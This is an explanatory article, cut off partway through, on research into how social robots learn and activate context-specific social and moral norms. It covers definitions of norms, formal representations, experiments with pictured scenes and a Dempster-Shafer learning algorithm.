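# How social robots learn which social and moral norms apply in which settings

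## What a norm is and what a robot needs in order to have one

A social robot works among people and interacts with them directly, for instance by carrying supplies through a hospital or helping a teacher in a classroom. People in such places follow norms, the social and moral rules that members of a community keep and expect one another to keep. Visitors to a library lower their voices, and colleagues in a boardroom wait for their turn to speak. Most people learn these rules without formal lessons and follow different ones in different settings. Since the mid-2010s, researchers in robotics and cognitive science have studied how a robot could learn a community's norms, recognise which ones apply in its current setting, and act on them.

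Much of this work grew out of two American grants. In 2014 the Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, backed a project on "moral competence" in autonomous robots at Tufts University, Brown University and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, led by the Tufts computer scientist Matthias Scheutz. Bertram Malle, the psychologist who led Brown's part, told Kevin Stacey in an interview for Brown's news site that a morally competent robot would know its community's norms, guide its behaviour by them, notice when others break them, and have the words to justify a violation or apologise for it. The second grant came from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, and went to Brown and Tufts under Malle's lead. DARPA's *Teaching Robots "Manners"* (2017) announced the end of that project and listed two results, a model of human norms that programmers can code into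 machines and an algorithm that learns norms for unfamiliar situations from human data. The two projects shared people and ideas. In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015) argued that a robot partner needs a "norm capacity", the ability to learn, represent, activate and apply norms. The printed version of 2017 acknowledges both funders.

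### The definition and its two conditions

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do something, or to refrain from it, in a particular context. The instruction is a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and enough of them demand of one another that they follow it. Actions include mental acts and omissions. Context covers the place, the time, the kind of event, and who is present in what role, so a waiter and a customer in the same restaurant face different norms.

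The first condition is about prevalence, the share of the community that follows the norm. The second is about normative demand, how strongly members insist on it. Malle and his co-authors give no figure for "enough", so borderline cases stay open. If four nurses in ten disinfect their hands at the door but all ten say that one should, one cannot tell from the definition alone whether the ward has that norm.

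Some theorists also require that violators face sanctions. Punishment does help maintain norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how people respond to social pressure and put pressure on others who transgress, and so collectively maintain the community's standards. Malle and colleagues accept that violations often bring criticism or worse, but they leave sanctions out of the definition because a community could conceivably uphold a norm without ever having to punish anyone.

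They also distinguish the norm from an individual's representation of it and compliance with it. The norm exists when the community meets both conditions. An individual represents the norm when he or she knows that the community meets them, and complies with it only by trying to follow the instruction for that reason. By this standard, a delivery robot that is quiet in a library only because its motors happen to run silently neither represents the norm of quiet nor complies with it.

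Some theorists of norms put less weight on rules in the head. Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues against the view that humans genetically inherit special mechanisms for processing rules, and she defines normativity by behaviour, such as compliance and enforcement. Malle and colleagues make no claim about genes, but they want the robot to store the norm, largely for practical reasons. A machine that has only learned to copy what people do, or to avoid what people punish, can at most report that an action is the "best" one in a situation. It cannot distinguish whether a norm, a desire or a habit made the action best, and it cannot detect a conflict between two norms.

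### Preferences, habits, goals and values

Norms differ from preferences and collective habits mainly in normative demand, the expectation that others will comply. Many coffee drinkers add milk, but nobody insists that others do the same, so Malle and colleagues class the practice as a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm because customers expect it of one another. Collective habits also lack this demand. Nearly everyone walks upright, for example, but because of anatomy. Goals belong to the agent who pursues them. The customer's goal is to get coffee, and the norm of queueing limits how he may get it.

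Some evidence suggests that ordinary people distinguish wishes from norms in roughly this way. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) showed participants pictures of everyday scenes, such as a restaurant or a beach, and had them type what one is supposed to do there. In a follow-up study, they also collected what people would want to do in the scenes. The two sets of answers overlapped but were clearly distinguishable. The paper summarises the follow-up in a few lines and gives no figure for the overlap, so the study is better evidence that the distinction exists than that it is sharp.

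A prescription is something one should do, a prohibition something one must not do, and a permission something one may do. Whatever is prescribed is also permitted, so a complete list of permissions for a library would include every prescription for it. In the same experiments, however, the researchers took the ten most frequent prescriptions for each of eight scenes and found that 37.5% of these 80 actions were missing from the permissions participants listed for the same scene. Thinking about what they *may* do apparently brings different actions to people's minds than thinking about what they *should* do.

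Values such as fairness, freedom and dignity are broader than norms. A norm specifies an action and a context, whereas a person can honour a value through many different actions in many places. The distinction is not sharp, however. *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2015) places both in a single system, with concrete rules at the bottom ("don't eat with your fingers"), principles such as politeness to the elderly in the middle, and abstract values at the top. Each lower level implements the one above it, and the arrangement varies somewhat with the context.

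There is no agreed border between social norms, like queueing, and moral norms, like not hitting people. *Norms*, a chapter in a handbook of moral psychology edited by Malle and Robbins (2025), argues that the two are difficult to separate without first adopting a specific theoretical position. Research on robots mostly treats them together.

### Degrees of demand

Talking on the phone on a train is less strongly prohibited than pushing a fellow passenger to the ground. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has traditionally ignored such differences and used one operator for each type of norm. To test whether people make finer distinctions, Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, examined the words they use to teach each other norms.

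In the first of his four studies, Malle recruited 120 people online and had each rank 23 English terms, either from "not prescribed" to "very strongly prescribed" or along the matching scale for prohibitions. After he excluded 26 people with empty or incomplete records, an individual's ranking correlated with the whole group's at an average of 0.60 for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. A second study used ratings from 1 to 10 instead, and the average positions of the terms that appeared in both studies correlated at 0.98. From the four studies, Malle built a scale with five levels of strength each for prescriptions and prohibitions. From weaker to stronger, the prescriptions include "called for", "expected" and "required", and the prohibitions include "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden".

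The participants only ordered English words, though, and Malle infers graded norms from that graded vocabulary. He argues that people would have had no reason to agree on the order if the terms were mere synonyms. This seems right, but it leaves open whether a person who hushes a neighbour in a library has any particular grade in mind.

Demand and prevalence usually rise and fall together, since people tend to follow the norms that others insist on. But when a community's norms are changing, demand may stay strong after many people have stopped complying, and many people may follow a weakly demanded norm simply because complying benefits them. Malle and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and other factors, such as the severity of the consequences, but they note that the exact relationship is unknown.

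Prevalence is also harder to measure than to define. The definition concerns how many people obey a norm, but the group's early studies measured how many agreed that it was in force, using the share of participants who named the norm when they saw a given scene. That share ranged from 94% for the most common norm to 21% for the eighth.

### The formula, and a robot with medicine to deliver

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, packed the definition into one expression:

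N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

Here S is the community, C is the context and A is the action. D gives the type of norm, the subscript f gives its demand (called "deontic force" in the 2020 paper), and P is the prevalence. The action may be as narrow as holding out a hand after the other person does, or as broad as showing respect, which again brings norms close to values.

The 2019 paper started from a simpler formula, C → D(A), which means that if the context holds, then the action is prescribed, prohibited or permitted. In logic, such an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false, so the rule "if you are in a library, you must sing" is true for anyone who is not in a library. Malle, Bello and Scheutz therefore preferred an operator that ties the action directly to the context, as the tuple does.

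The two papers also use different scales for demand. The 2019 scale runs from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed), and the 2020 scale runs from −1 (strongest prohibitions) through 0 (permissions) to +1 (strongest prescriptions). Doubling an old value and subtracting one converts it to the new scale, so 0.75 becomes +0.5. The new scale is more convenient because the sign gives the type of norm and the distance from zero gives its strength. The earlier paper mentions a proposal to express prevalence as the width of a confidence interval around the demand, while the tuple has a separate slot for prevalence and allows intervals for both numbers.

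Malle and colleagues illustrate how a robot would use such norms with the example of a robot nurse assistant on a hospital ward. The robot is at the front desk when the supervising nurse tells it to deliver Ms. Jones' medication to her room. One useful norm is to be quiet in a patient's room, and another is to announce itself when it brings medication there. The second norm could be written as a tuple in which S is the ward's staff and patients, C is "in a patient's room, delivering medication", A is "announce yourself", the demand is +0.7 and the prevalence is 0.9, with both numbers invented for illustration.

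In 2020 this robot was a design, and its designers wrote that a full test was still to come. In the doctoral thesis *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) notes that medical robots already deliver medications and lab samples, but that artificial agents still lack social and moral competence.

According to Malle and colleagues, each type of norm affects a robot's planning differently. A prescription creates a goal, and the strength of its demand sets the goal's priority. A permission confirms a goal the robot already has. A prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal when an action or consequence along the way is prohibited. Checking every possible plan against every prohibition would soon overwhelm the robot, so they suggest that it start with prescriptions, comparing a new goal with the few things it should do in its current context. If it finds no match, it can ask for clarification.

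### Planning with rewards and with rules

Most of the robots in this literature plan with a Markov decision process, or MDP, a mathematical description of a task in which actions have uncertain results. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function and a reward function. For the nurse assistant, a state might record where the robot is, whether the door is open and who has the medicine. The transition function gives the probability of ending up in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward function, R_a(s, s′), gives that step a score. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the planner looks for the policy that collects the largest total reward, often discounting later rewards. In reinforcement learning, the agent does not know the rewards in advance and learns them through experience.

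Suppose the robot earns 10 points for a delivery and loses 1 for every step, to make it hurry. It earns 6 points by taking the shortest way to Ms. Jones' bedside, which is four steps. If it stops at the door to announce itself, it takes one more step and earns 5. The policy with the highest reward is therefore to walk in unannounced. Malle and colleagues call such a machine "the ultimate rationally selfish agent", for which the end entirely justifies the means. They point out that polite and blunt delivery of the same information lead to the same outcome and so earn the same reward. The reward could also count the patient's happiness, which politeness may increase, but they argue that the robot would then have to track people's mental states and tune its rewards to them, whereas a norm gives value to the polite action directly.

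This objection applies more to the usual choice of rewards than to the mathematics. The function R_a(s, s′) already depends on the action, so a designer can subtract 3 points for entering unannounced. Barging in then yields 3 points and the polite route yields 5, so the robot announces itself. The hard part is knowing which actions to penalize in each context and by how much, and that information has to come from the community. Malle and colleagues would penalize the robot for breaking a norm, with a larger penalty for a more strongly demanded norm, and they expect the robot to use these penalties to settle conflicts between norms. They would not reward mere compliance, because the robot would then earn points endlessly for every prohibition it wasn't breaking, such as for each object it wasn't crashing into.

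Many norms concern the order of events, and for these researchers use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its basic vocabulary includes "always", "eventually" and "until". In linear temporal logic, the variety that Malle and colleagues mention for robots, a rule for the nurse assistant could read:

¬enter U announced

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until", so the formula means "do not enter until you have announced yourself". A robot that reaches the door, speaks and then enters satisfies the rule. If it enters before speaking, it breaks the rule at the moment of entry, and a later apology does not undo the violation. The standard "until" also requires that the announcement eventually happens, so a robot that stays at the front desk and never announces itself breaks the rule too. A weaker "until" drops this requirement where it is unwanted.

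Rules of this kind are hard to represent in an MDP, because a policy depends only on the current state, and whether the robot has spoken is a fact about the past. The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state, here as one extra entry recording whether the robot has announced itself. That can double the number of states, and ten independent rules of the same sort could multiply it by 1,024. Malle and colleagues worry about this kind of explosion when a robot has to keep track of history. They propose giving each context its own MDP, containing only the norms that apply there.

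## Evidence that settings call up their own networks of norms

Giving each context its own planning problem works only if norms come in bundles that belong to particular contexts. In their 2015 chapter, Malle and colleagues proposed that the human mind organises norms this way, and that entering a context activates the right ones, bringing them to mind or readying them for use. Reza Ghanadan, who managed the project for DARPA, said in 2017 that contexts tie norms together into networks, and that particular features of the world trigger these networks.

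### The network hypothesis

In 2019 Malle and colleagues proposed a possible structure for such a network. Each node is an instruction, such as "be quiet", together with the strength of its demand. A link between two nodes represents the probability that both norms come to mind in the same context, so "be quiet" would have a strong link to "return your books" and hardly any to "put on sunscreen". More prevalent or more important norms form a core, and weaker ones lie at the periphery. They illustrated this with a network of the prescriptions that people had listed for a picture of a library, with larger circles for norms that more people mentioned.

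They also expected the network to have a "small-world" structure, as networks of word meanings do. Each node in such a network links to only a few others, and its neighbours mostly link to one another, yet a short chain of links connects any two nodes. Norms would then form dense clusters for the library, the restaurant and the beach, with a few shared norms connecting them. Because norms are so specific to contexts, they thought these clusters would be even tighter than those of word meanings, with fewer links between them. They offered all of this as a hypothesis and called the library network preliminary.

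### Two models of activation

The group has described two ways in which a setting could call up its norms. In a context-first model, the person or robot collects features of the surroundings until one context is clearly more likely than any other, and that context then activates its whole set of norms. Some of a context's usual features can be enough to identify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of libraries and 90% of bookshops have bookshelves near the door, while 80% of libraries and 10% of bookshops have reading desks. A robot that sees both features, treats them as independent and has no other reason to favour either place would put the odds of being in a library at 0.72 to 0.09, a probability of 89%.

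In a feature-first model, each feature activates its own norms, without any label for the context. A chair calls up the norms for sitting, someone else's phone calls up the norm against touching it, and a person giving a speech calls up silence. The right set of norms emerges because the relevant features tend to occur together.

The models lead to different mistakes. In a furniture shop full of bookshelves, a context-first robot that recognises the shop will speak normally, but if it mistakes the shop for a library, it will apply the whole set of library norms. A feature-first robot may lower its voice near the shelves, unless the price tags and sales staff activate other norms strongly enough. The feature-first robot would probably cope better with a birthday party in a patient's room, because it doesn't need a category for that combination.

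Malle and colleagues also describe a mixture of the two, in which a few salient objects activate some norms, these norms make one context more likely than the others, and the person then looks for further features that would confirm it. A later section covers how well machines recognise contexts.

### Listing norms for a picture

Earlier research had shown that surroundings can bring a norm to mind. For example, the sight of a library activated the norm of quiet, and litter on the floor activated the norm against littering. The group ran the generation experiment, the picture-and-typing task described earlier, to find out how many norms a scene activates and how many are unique to it.

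The study used pictures of eight scenes: a vegetable harvest, a jogging path, a restaurant, a public restroom, a cave, a beach, a boardroom and a library. Each participant saw four of them and had 60 seconds per picture to type as many answers as possible to a single question: what one is supposed to do there, allowed to do there, or not allowed to do there. In the version that Malle and colleagues published in 2021, a short sentence before each picture also gave the participant a role, such as farm worker, so the picture was not the only source of context.

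Three papers report results from this design. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) covers 100 participants and focuses on permissions. The 2020 paper by Malle and colleagues covers prescriptions and prohibitions from 80 people, and the 2021 paper covers all three types of norm from 119. The last two samples probably overlap, since 80 is about two thirds of 119 and the results for prescriptions are the same.

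People agreed more than one might expect from such an open question. For the library, Sarathy and colleagues found that 84% of participants listed reading as permitted and 68% listed studying. Reading came second on average, whereas a random order would have put it fourth. "Being quiet" appeared on only 32% of the lists, and usually late, perhaps because participants were asked what is permitted and few people think of silence that way.

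The norms were also quite specific to their scenes. In 2020 Malle and colleagues took the ten prescriptions that people mentioned most often for each of eight scenes and found that 70 of the 80 (87.5%) appeared on only one scene's list. Of the 80 prohibitions, 37 (46%) appeared on only one list. A prescription recurred in an average of 0.125 other scenes, and a prohibition in 1.05, out of a possible seven.

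To check that participants were not just free-associating, Malle and colleagues asked other people what came to mind when they looked at the same pictures. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched the content of any of the ten most common associations.

### Why the uniqueness figures differ

Published figures for the share of norms unique to one scene range from 46% to 95%, largely because the researchers counted different things. The type of norm matters most. In 2021 Malle and colleagues reported 87.5% for prescriptions, 82.5% for permissions and 48.8% for prohibitions, for an overall figure of 72.9%. The 46% figure is also for prohibitions. It differs from the 48.8% by two norms out of 80, and neither paper explains the difference.

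Malle and colleagues give the 95% figure for prescriptions in their 2019 paper but do not state how long the lists were. The counting rule could account for much of the gap. Five prescriptions in the later papers appeared on two lists each, so they fill ten of the 80 places and leave 87.5% unique. Counting each norm once gives 75 different prescriptions, of which 70, or 93%, are unique.

The result for permissions in Sarathy and colleagues is ambiguous in a similar way. They found that only five of the 56 actions on their top-seven lists appeared in more than one scene. If "five" counts places on the lists, 91% of the places held an action unique to one scene. If it counts distinct actions, each fills at least two places, so at most 82% did. They also counted close variants such as "listening" and "listening to music" as separate actions, while the coders for the later papers merged answers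 with similar meanings. Strict coding and shorter lists both make a norm less likely to recur across scenes.

A larger problem for all of these numbers is that the researchers chose the eight scenes partly because they were distinct from each other, and a cave and a boardroom share few norms. Malle and colleagues acknowledge this, but they write that the distinct scenes make specificity *lower* than it would be for, say, eight different eating places, when the reasoning seems to require that it be higher. Eight restaurants would presumably share norms about ordering, paying and not shouting at the staff, so far fewer than 87.5% of their prescriptions would be unique. The scenes were also all public, so the experiment provides no evidence about kitchens or bedrooms at home, where many companion robots would work.

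Similar contexts are harder for a robot to tell apart. A hospital robot will often need to distinguish a patient's room during a family visit from the same room during an examination, but none of the three papers tests contexts that similar.

### Recognising norms when asked

A norm can apply in a scene without being among the first things people type, so participants in the detection experiment judged actions that the researchers supplied. They saw the same pictures, four each, with 14 actions per picture in random order. Seven were "local", the actions that people in the generation experiment had listed most often for that scene. The other seven were "imported" from the top-seven lists of other scenes. For the library, the local permissions included reading and using computers, and the imported ones included eating, filling boxes and washing hands. Participants pressed a key for yes or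 no, and each answered about only one type of norm.

Sarathy and colleagues recruited 360 people and reported the results for permissions. Participants accepted local actions as permitted 97.2% of the time, in about 1,100 milliseconds on average, and imported actions 66.1% of the time. Acceptance of imported actions varied widely by scene, from 43% for the library to 75% for the jogging path, where a person may do most things. To measure how well people told the two kinds of action apart, they used d′, a statistic from signal detection theory. It converts each rate of yes answers to a position on a standard normal curve, z, and subtracts one from the other:

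d′ = z(0.972) − z(0.661) ≈ 1.91 − 0.42 = 1.49

A value of zero would mean that people accepted both kinds of action equally often.

In 2021 Malle and colleagues published results for all three types from what appears to be the same experiment, with the same number of recruits, the same pictures and the same wording. For prohibitions, a yes means the action is forbidden. The times are for yes answers only.

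| Type of norm | Yes to local actions | Yes to imported actions | Time, local | Time, imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1,087 ms | 1,330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1,095 ms | 1,318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1,522 ms | 1,374 ms |

In the 2015 chapter, Malle and colleagues noted that "enough" people for a norm will typically mean a majority. Only the few most common norms of a scene would reach a majority in the lists that people typed, but nearly all the local prescriptions and permissions do when yes answers are counted. The typed lists measure what people think of within a minute, so robot designers who relied on them alone would badly underestimate how widely people share a norm.

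The same rates weaken the claim that norms are specific to their settings, since participants said that about half of the prescriptions imported from other scenes applied too. Malle and colleagues draw the same conclusion. A norm missing from a scene's list can still hold there but be weaker or harder to recall.

Two design choices bias the results in opposite directions. The researchers left out imported actions that would have been absurd in the new scene, such as checking out books in a public restroom. Those are the most specific norms, so leaving them out makes people look less sensitive to the setting than they are. The 2021 analysis also excluded 17 of 339 participants because they had said yes to five or fewer of the 28 local actions. These people may well have misunderstood the task, but excluding them raises the acceptance of local actions by about four percentage points.

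The speed of the answers is less clear evidence that pictures *activate* norms. People accepted local prescriptions about a quarter of a second faster than imported ones, and Malle and colleagues infer that the picture had already activated the local norms. But people also answer faster when they are sure, and they agreed almost unanimously about local prescriptions while splitting about evenly on imported ones. Pictures of places may also bring to mind the actions that typically happen there, whether or not any norm governs them. The association test provides evidence against this second explanation for the typed lists, but the researchers did not run a comparable control for reaction times.

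### Why prohibitions behave differently

Prohibitions were weaker on almost every measure. Participants in 2021 typed an average of 4.95 prohibitions per scene, against 6.37 prescriptions and 7.03 permissions. They also agreed less about prohibitions. Across the ten most common norms of a scene, an average of 27% of participants named a given prohibition and 37% a given prescription. Participants were slower to recognise prohibitions, and recognised local ones no faster than others.

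Prescriptions were more tightly linked to their contexts than prohibitions were, although one might have expected the reverse because people generally react more strongly to bad things than to good ones. Malle and colleagues explain the result by the norms' different uses. A prescription tells a person who enters a room what to do, so it is useful to recall on entering. A prohibition only matters once somebody considers doing the forbidden thing. A beach that bans nudity needs an explicit rule because some beaches allow it, but no beach allows murder, and nobody arriving at one thinks about that prohibition. Recalling every such prohibition on arrival would waste effort.

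The researchers tested one of several other possible explanations, that "not allowed" contains a negation, which takes longer to process. In a replication with 120 people per type of norm and 30 seconds per picture, they asked what was "forbidden" instead, and the differences remained. In the detection experiment, people took about 100 milliseconds longer to respond to "not allowed" than to "forbidden", but they responded to both much more slowly than to any wording for prescriptions or permissions.

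A second explanation is that prohibitions apply more widely, so people are right to accept the imported ones. Malle and colleagues reject it because d′ was 0.50 for prohibitions and 1.44 for prescriptions, which they take to show that people have real difficulty telling local and imported prohibitions apart. This argument is weak because the calculation treats each yes to an imported action as a failure to discriminate, so prohibitions that do hold everywhere would lower d′ just as confusion would. Better evidence for their view is that people accepted only 83% of the *local* prohibitions, which wide applicability cannot explain.

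People took longer over local prohibitions than imported ones, but this odd result may be accidental. The researchers had no explanation for it, and reported that in a replication under way with new scenes, people answered equally slowly for both. They also concede that dangerous places might activate more prohibitions, and more specific ones, than a library or a restaurant does, which seems plausible for a place such as a chemical store.

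In 2020 Malle and colleagues concluded that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because people there will think of them at once and expect the robot to comply. This is the evidence behind their advice, described earlier, that planning should start from prescriptions. It supports the advice on grounds of efficiency, but it does not show that prohibitions matter less, since breaking a rule that nobody bothers to list may do the most harm.

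### Do single objects activate norms?

A photograph shows a whole scene, so both models of activation predict the same results in the experiments above. Telling the models apart would require showing people only parts of a scene. At the start of their 2021 paper, Malle and colleagues ask whether bookshelves alone could activate the norm of quiet, but their experiments do not test this. No such experiment by the group appears to have been published since. The 2024 curriculum vitae of co-author Vivienne Chi lists a manuscript with Malle, "Towards a Model of Social Norm Activation", as in preparation.

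Older work outside the group bears on the question but does not settle it. de Kort, McCalley and Midden (2008), in *Persuasive Trash Cans*, studied whether the design of a trash can activates norms about littering. In a scenario study, participants judged a person who littered, and explicit activation of a norm affected their judgments more than implicit activation did. An object can evidently activate a norm, but stating the norm outright has more effect. A trash can is also a special case because it is made for the action that the norm prescribes, whereas a bookshelf is not made for silence.

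Stanford's business school reported experiments in which people who had seen objects associated with business then thought or acted more competitively (Stanford GSB, 2004). The effect was strongest in deliberately ambiguous situations, and participants denied that the objects had influenced them. Because these experiments measured behaviour, they cannot show that a norm, rather than a mood or a goal, caused the effect. Later attempts to replicate priming effects of this kind have also had mixed results.

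Even a reliable effect would not show which model is right. A briefcase might activate norms of competition directly, as the feature-first model has it, or it might suggest an office, which then activates its norms. A better test would put the object in a setting that conflicts with its usual one. If people in a furniture shop are quicker to recognise "be quiet" when bookshelves are in view, the shelves have an effect that the shop setting does not.

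### Tests of the network, in people and in robots

Two years after they published the library diagram, Malle and colleagues wrote that they had no direct evidence yet of how norm representations are organised, apart from one correlation. People tended to list more widely shared norms earlier (a correlation of −0.26 across the ten most common norms of each type). This fits the idea of a core that comes to mind first, but the correlation is modest, as a norm's position in the list and its level of agreement share only about 7% of their variance. Chi's conference talk the same year, *Dos and Don'ts in Social Contexts* (2021), reported that prescriptions and prohibitions also differ in their structural organisation, but the published summary gives no data. No later test of core, periphery or small-world structure has turned up.

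The published lists allow a rough check of the small-world claim. If norms are linked when they come to mind for the same scene, the top-ten prescriptions form eight clusters, and only the five prescriptions that appear on two lists can connect them. Joining eight clusters into a single network takes at least seven connections, so the prescriptions fall into at least three separate pieces with no path between them. Prohibitions recur often enough to connect all eight scenes. Longer lists would add bridges between the prescription clusters, and the detection experiment suggests that there are many weak ones, because people accepted half the imported prescriptions. Still, the claims that norms are specific to their contexts and that they form a small-world network are in tension, because more specific norms leave fewer links between contexts.

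Lists of norms also cannot show that the norms are linked in memory. People may list "be quiet" and "return your books" together only because the picture of the library activates each norm separately. Malle and colleagues mention this possibility. They also point out that links between norms could not simply copy links between words, since "table" and "chair" are close in meaning, but people should eat at one and sit on the other.

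Other accounts explain norms without a network. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* argues that varied psychological mechanisms underlie norms, rather than one distinctive system. If so, norms may not share a single format. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as predictors that complete patterns, much as a large language model does. On their theory, a person in effect asks "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?", and norms depend on context because the answer varies with the situation. The results for pictured scenes fit this theory about as well as they fit a network, since both imply that a picture of a library will favour reading over filling boxes.

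Robots that follow norms have mostly stored them in simpler ways. Sarathy and colleagues group norms that share one context and one type into a "norm frame", which doesn't link the norms to one another. They trained a learning algorithm on the detection data in that format, which the next section describes. In *What am I allowed to do here?*, Ayub and Wagner (2020) took the humanoid robot Pepper through several locations, where it learned to classify each scene and then learned that scene's norms by questioning a human partner. This approach is close to the context-first model.

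Ribino and Lodato describe a robot in a post office that changes its plan under a numbered norm when an elderly customer arrives. One feature triggers one norm, as in the feature-first model. They cite the 2015 chapter on networks, but a list of rules would be enough for this example. In *SONAR*, Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024) combine a model of beliefs, desires and intentions with large language models and fuzzy logic, in which statements can be true to a degree. They do not name a norm network among the components.

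None of these robots stores how likely two norms are to come to mind together, and no other robot is known to do so. Storing such links would require memory and a great deal of data, and a table is probably enough in a building with a dozen well-defined contexts. The links might help where the table has no entry, as with the birthday party in the patient's room. A robot that had recognised two or three applicable norms could use the links to guess the others, and then ask a nurse whether it had guessed right.

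## Learning uncertain norms from people's judgments

People often disagree about whether a norm holds. In the detection experiment, 42% of the participants who judged the picture of the library said that talking was permitted there. A robot that learns from such answers needs to record both how they split and how many it has collected, since agreement between two people is weaker evidence for a norm than agreement among thirty. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle gave each norm a pair of numbers to represent this information, and wrote an algorithm that learns the numbers from yes and no answers. They took the pair from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s and that engineers use to combine readings from several sensors.

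### Belief, plausibility and the interval between them

The theory starts with a set of possible answers to a question, of which exactly one is true. For the question "Is talking allowed in this library?" the set is {yes, no}. Based on the evidence, the theory assigns each subset a "mass", with the masses adding up to 1 and the empty subset getting 0. Mass on {yes} or {no} represents evidence for that answer, and mass on {yes, no} represents evidence that doesn't decide between them.

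Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot's evidence puts 0.5 on {yes}, 0.2 on {no} and 0.3 on {yes, no}. The belief in an answer is the mass that supports it directly. Its plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the belief in the opposite answer:

Bel(yes) = 0.5

Pl(yes) = 1 − Bel(no) = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Together, the lower and upper bounds form the uncertainty interval [0.5, 0.8]. An interval of [0, 1] means the robot has no evidence, [1, 1] means a certain yes, and [0, 0] means a certain no. An interval of [0.5, 0.5] means the evidence is complete and evenly balanced.

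Sarathy and colleagues attach such an interval to each norm:

N := D_C^[α, β] A

C, A and D again stand for the context, the action and the type of norm (obligatory, forbidden or permissible). In the interval [α, β], α is the belief that the norm applies and β is the plausibility. In their invented example of a library, being quiet is obligatory with [0.9, 1], yelling is forbidden with [0.9, 1], and talking is forbidden with [0.3, 0.6]. The centre of the interval is the agent's best estimate of whether the norm applies, and the width is supposed to show how much evidence the agent has. The example doesn't follow this consistently, because they describe [0, 0.3], for an obligation to talk, as narrow and [0.3, 0.6] as wider, although both are 0.3 wide.

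The algorithm learns one norm frame at a time, such as the prohibitions on yelling and talking in the library. Each piece of data consists of a source, whether each norm in the frame holds according to that source (true, false or unknown), and a weight for how much to rely on the source. A source can be a visitor, a librarian or a sign at the entrance. Observed behaviour can also be used as data, so a person who keeps quiet counts as endorsing the norm of quiet, although people may keep quiet for unrelated reasons.

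### Why they did not use Bayesian probability

Bayesian probability, the usual alternative, assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence arrives, called a prior, and revises it with each observation. Sarathy and colleagues preferred Dempster-Shafer theory because it lets an agent represent ignorance and ambiguity by placing mass on a set of answers without dividing it among them. It also needs no prior, which helps when nobody could justify one. They add that the uncertainty it represents is in the agent's knowledge of the world.

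That last reason doesn't separate the two theories, since many Bayesians also treat probabilities as an agent's degrees of belief. The argument from ignorance works against a Bayesian who gives "talking is permitted" a single probability, because 0.5 could mean either no answers or fifteen yeses and fifteen noes. But a Bayesian can instead spread a probability distribution over the share of the community that would say yes. This distribution is flat before any answers and peaks around one half after fifteen yeses and fifteen noes. Its average is 0.5 in both cases, but it is narrower after the thirty answers.

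The prior is therefore the more serious issue. It matters a lot when a robot has judgments from three people and very little when it has them from thirty. The weights for old and new evidence in the 2017 algorithm are also arbitrary.

### How the algorithm updates a norm

The algorithm starts each norm at [0, 1] and takes in one person's answers at a time. For each norm it computes a weighted average of the old interval and the new answer:

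Bel_new(N) = p₁ · Bel_old(N) + p₂ · Bel(N | d)

Pl_new(N) = p₁ · Pl_old(N) + p₂ · Pl(N | d)

The weights p₁ and p₂ add up to 1. The expression Bel(N | d) is the belief in norm N given the new answers d, and the formula for it is

Bel(N | d) = Bel(N ∩ d) / [Bel(N ∩ d) + Pl(d \ N)]

where N ∩ d means that both hold, and d \ N that d holds without N. If the new evidence is a definite yes, the belief that both hold is 1 and the plausibility of d without N is 0, so the result is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. The matching formula for plausibility also gives 1, so a definite yes enters the average as [1, 1], and a definite no enters as [0, 0].

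The paper does not state the weights, so this example uses p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.2. If the first person says that talking is permitted, the belief becomes 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the plausibility becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, which gives the interval [0.20, 1.00]. The table shows how the interval changes over three answers, two yes and one no.

| Order of answers | After the first | After the second | After the third |
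|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, no | [0.20, 1.00] | [0.36, 1.00] | [0.29, 0.80] |
| yes, no, yes | [0.20, 1.00] | [0.16, 0.80] | [0.33, 0.84] |
| no, yes, yes | [0.00, 0.80] | [0.20, 0.84] | [0.36, 0.87] |

The order matters because each new answer multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 0.8, so the latest answer counts most. The width is the same in every row because a definite answer has no width of its own. Whatever the person says, each answer multiplies the existing width by 0.8, which gives 0.8³, or 0.51, after three answers.

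The printed algorithm fails because it computes Bel(N | d) from the agent's old beliefs, whereas these two equations compute it from the new evidence alone. All the mass starts on the whole set of possibilities, so the old belief in any particular combination of answers is zero. If the first answer is yes, the formula for belief then divides zero by zero, and if it is no, the formula for plausibility does. The equations avoid this problem and closely reproduce the published results, so the researchers very likely used them.

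### A library, a boardroom and two agents

To test the algorithm, Sarathy and colleagues simulated two agents that move from a general library area into a boardroom and learn which actions people permit in each. The agents learned from participants' answers in the detection experiment. These answers covered reading, talking, walking and listening in both rooms, with different rates of approval. They covered computer use only in the library and drinking only in the boardroom, so the agents also had to handle missing data.

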